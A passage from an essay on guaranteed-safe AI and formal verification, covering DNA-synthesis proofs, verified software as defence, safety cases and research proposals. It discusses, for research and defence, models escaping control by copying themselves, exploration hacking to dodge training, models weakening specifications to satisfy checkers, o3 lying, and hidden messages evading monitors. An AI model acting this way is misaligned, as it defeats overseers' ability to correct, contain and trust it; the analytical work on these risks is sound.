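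The dispute is sharpest over machines that make DNA. Max Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that such machines should run only with a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that a sequence is safe for humans, which he says would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson compares the task with a leading simulation from 2022, which covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell. He argues that scientists could predict precisely what a new virus would do only by simulating a whole human body for years, using measurements of that body far more detailed than anyone can make.

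The replies give up on exact prediction. Let H be the set of harmful sequences and A the set that a machine agrees to make. The machine is safe in this respect if

A ∩ H = ∅,

meaning that the sets have no members in common. Nobody needs to know exactly where H ends if A stays well clear of it. Ammann calls this kind of caution a sound overapproximation. It treats some harmless sequences as harmful, but never the reverse.

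Omohundro says critics misread his proposal, in which a biosafety board would write a list of permitted sequences. The proof would show only that a rogue AI can't make the machine produce anything else. This is much easier to prove because the board still makes the biological judgements, but the proof wouldn't catch a mistake in the list.

Ammann would like a check that can also approve new sequences. For a virus, she proposes modelling how each of its proteins interacts with proteins on the surface of human cells. If none could help the virus enter a cell, the virus couldn't infect a person. The model would need to cover only a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres, not a whole body. The check would reject some useful gene therapies, and she accepts that the full system she imagines is too hard to build with current technology. The check also covers only one route to harm,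 since a toxin can injure someone without a virus entering a cell.

Dickson also describes guaranteed safe AI as promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñé objects that its specifications can instead put a limit on the probability of harm.

A proof about an AI system is only useful if it describes the system that is actually running. Dickson asks how a buyer would know that the circuits match the proof and that nobody has added a back door. Someone using a chatbot on a remote server can't inspect anything. In a 2026 programme thesis, Ammann treats this as an open problem and suggests drawing on supply-chain security and on cryptographic proofs that could confirm the match without revealing anything else about the system.

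Hatfield-Dodds wasn't persuaded by her earlier defence. In a comment under her essay, he complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, but about frontier AI when explaining why it is important. He called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another reader thought this unfair, since the original paper was less than a year old. The large successes since then have been in software, and Safeguarded AI has put cybersecurity first, so his objection still applies to biology and human behaviour, but much less to code.

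### Proved software as a defence

The resilience claim does not depend on a theory of human values. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues for proving that vulnerabilities are absent instead of racing to patch them. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann compares the threat of AI-assisted hacking to the millennium bug, which caused little damage because thousands of teams had prepared for it.

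The cryptographic library libcrux shows how much this defence depends on the specification. *How to solve secure program synthesis* (von Hippel, Henniger, Dougherty and Miyazono, 2026) describes it as formally verified but full of serious vulnerabilities, which the proofs missed because they covered only narrow, unrelated properties.

Dougherty therefore treats proof as one of several layers of defence. Each layer has holes, but an attacker must get through all of them to succeed. Verified software can also protect people from a model that tries to escape human control. Dougherty recalls that a researcher whose plans for containing AI relied heavily on SSH, a standard tool for connecting to other computers, asked him to make sure it wasn't broken. If a model did copy itself to outside machines, well-defended power grids and water systems would make it harder for the model to cause a catastrophe.

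Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified tools but doesn't think they replace safety work on general AI systems. He expects that conventional, verified software written by AI would perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people would keep using general models for those tasks and the risks would remain. He also thinks that restricting AI to writing such software would be unstable, because someone could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action a robot should take next and carrying out the answer.

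Omohundro replies that nobody has to give up machine learning. A network could use any method to find a solution, as long as a gatekeeper checked a proof before the solution affected the world. This resolves the complaint about performance wherever people can state the requirement. It doesn't stop someone else from running the same network without a gatekeeper, so Omohundro also wants infrastructure that a powerful AI could not subvert.

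Hatfield-Dodds concludes that better software security would be great but is "not really an AI safety agenda", although it can be part of one. Other commenters answered that AI companies have to keep their models from being stolen. A well-behaved model offers less protection if a hostile government can steal and retrain it.

Both sides have a point, because security restricts attackers but offers little protection from a system that people have chosen to trust. An agent with permission to run a company's payroll can do damage without exploiting any bugs. Dalrymple now accepts that some rogue AI is coming, and hopes that many aligned systems will use proofs to cooperate against it. Under that plan, formal methods would make aligned AI more effective, but someone would still have to align it.

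### Could better proof tools make dangerous agents more capable?

A reader of von Hippel's agenda asked whether the research might backfire, since tools that help a model write correct programs could also help a misaligned model carry out its plans. Von Hippel shared the concern. He expected AI to surpass people at software engineering in less than two years whatever he did, but was unsure whether it would be any good at formal methods by then. He preferred to push formal methods forward so that people would have some chance of control. He said he might be "disastrously wrong" and invited arguments against his view.

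His answer assumes that ordinary coding ability would improve anyway while proof ability might lag behind. Proof ability has since improved very quickly, as the VeriContest results show. This weakens the case for pushing it further, since companies are already doing so. It also means one more prover would add little to what dangerous agents can do.

Other evidence supports the reader's view. Von Hippel and his co-authors want formal specifications to make coding agents faster as well as safer, and suggest that specifications would help agents understand large codebases. The model that Ma and colleagues trained fixed more ordinary bugs when it had help with its proofs. Dougherty takes the risk seriously enough to have kept some ideas about program synthesis to himself, because he wasn't convinced they would help defenders more than attackers.

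The objection applies much less to other parts of the research. A better proof checker or a tool that exposes gaps in a specification mainly helps the person supervising the agent. The objection is strongest for general training in planning and coding, because the agent keeps those skills even if nobody checks its work. This is a good reason to fund specification tools and checkers ahead of more capable provers.

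### Training and safety cases

Developers can both train models to behave well and check what the models produce. Training affects what a model tries to do, including on tasks that have no specification. A formal check limits the damage when training fails, but only for the properties that someone has specified.

Von Hippel and his co-authors suggest one way to combine them. A small model that people can steer reliably would help them state the properties they want, while a more powerful and less trusted model would write the code and proof. The arrangement makes sense only if the small model is trustworthy and can notice important omissions. They also argue that specification work would remain even if AI were aligned. A product manager and an engineering manager can want different things from a program without either having bad values.

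Using proofs as a training reward is riskier than using them as a final check. Dalrymple advises AI companies against reinforcement learning with automatically verifiable rewards, and blames too much of it for OpenAI's o3 model lying. He would rather have models judge their own work against broader principles. He says his evidence is too personal to pass on, so his claim is a hypothesis. But it is plausible, because a model can learn to satisfy a checker by any means available, as models did when they weakened specifications during training.

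Developers could combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The table shows part of an imaginary case, with invented probabilities, for an AI agent that writes control software for a waterworks.

| What has to be true | Evidence | Chance that it is false |
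|---|---|---|
| The software meets its specification | Machine-checked proof | 0.1% |
| The specification covers every serious hazard | Expert review and simulated accidents | 3% |
| The agent can act only through the checked software | Attacks on the sandbox | 1% |
| The agent hasn't misled the people writing the specification | Tests of its honesty and evidence about its training | 2% |

If harm requires at least one of these claims to be false, the probability of harm is at most the sum, 6.1%. Without the proof, the first figure might have been 10%, giving a limit of 16%. The proof is worth having, but further proofs about the software cannot bring the limit below 6%. The last row is an alignment question and would need different evidence.

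Pfau writes that the best such evidence would be a proof that a model obeys a specification on every input, for example that it only ever writes safe code without back doors. He says this "seems hard". Tests alone are much easier but can't cover every case in advance. As a middle course, he proposes combining a theorem about where training should lead with evidence that training got there.

Pfau's example is debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other. The theorem would be that at equilibrium, when no debater can do better by changing strategy, the debaters are honest. One obstacle is that a dishonest debater can hide a mistake in an argument too complicated for anyone to follow. Pfau describes work on a new protocol that changes who has to break a claim into smaller parts, which should solve this problem under certain assumptions.

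The theorem applies only if the model reaches equilibrium. In exploration hacking, a model deliberately avoids trying some of the behaviour that training would reward. Its scores level off and training appears to have finished, but the model has kept its old strategy. Pfau suggests making small changes to the weights to test whether the apparent equilibrium is stable, or searching inside the model for inputs that would make it misbehave. He says researchers are still far from a training method with strong guarantees against exploration hacking.

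This approach uses proof for the part of alignment people can state exactly, and experiments for the rest. It is weaker than a proof about the finished model, but it could still support some conclusions about cases nobody has tested.

### Research that would connect proved code to alignment

Ammann's programme thesis accepts that the benefit people can get from untrusted AI still depends partly on how aligned and reliable it is. Experiments could measure that dependence. The following results would each count as progress:

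| Question | Result that would count as progress |
|---|---|
| Can people notice when an AI system leaves something out of a specification? | Ordinary developers find most deliberately planted omissions, in less time than they need to review the code |
| Can unique answers prevent hidden messages in useful work? | A model completes a real engineering task with a proof of uniqueness, and a second model can't recover a message that the first tried to hide |
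| Does proved software withstand capable attackers? | With equal time and money, attackers break it much less often than similar unproved software, including by routes outside the theorem |
| Can researchers tell whether training has reached equilibrium? | A test identifies models that researchers trained to hide behaviour, without wrongly flagging most ordinary models |
| Does training on proofs change a model's honesty or general abilities? | Two copies of a model differ only in this training, and researchers measure how often each deceives people and how well each performs other tasks |

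ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes its cybersecurity call as a test of whether AI-enabled formal methods can make strong cyber defence practical at scale. The call's red teams could provide the first good evidence on the question about attackers, especially if they also attack comparable software that has no proofs. The experiment with two copies would test both Dalrymple's warning and the worry about more capable agents.

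AI companies would still have to use the results. In *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods* (2026), Dougherty assumes that progress in secure program synthesis won't reach AI security by default. He describes one early exception, muInference, which runs a small AI model in an isolated environment on the verified seL4 microkernel. It uses only an ordinary processor, whereas frontier models need many specialised chips. It would be more convincing if a leading AI company ran its own untrusted agents inside a verified container while outside attackers tried to help them escape.
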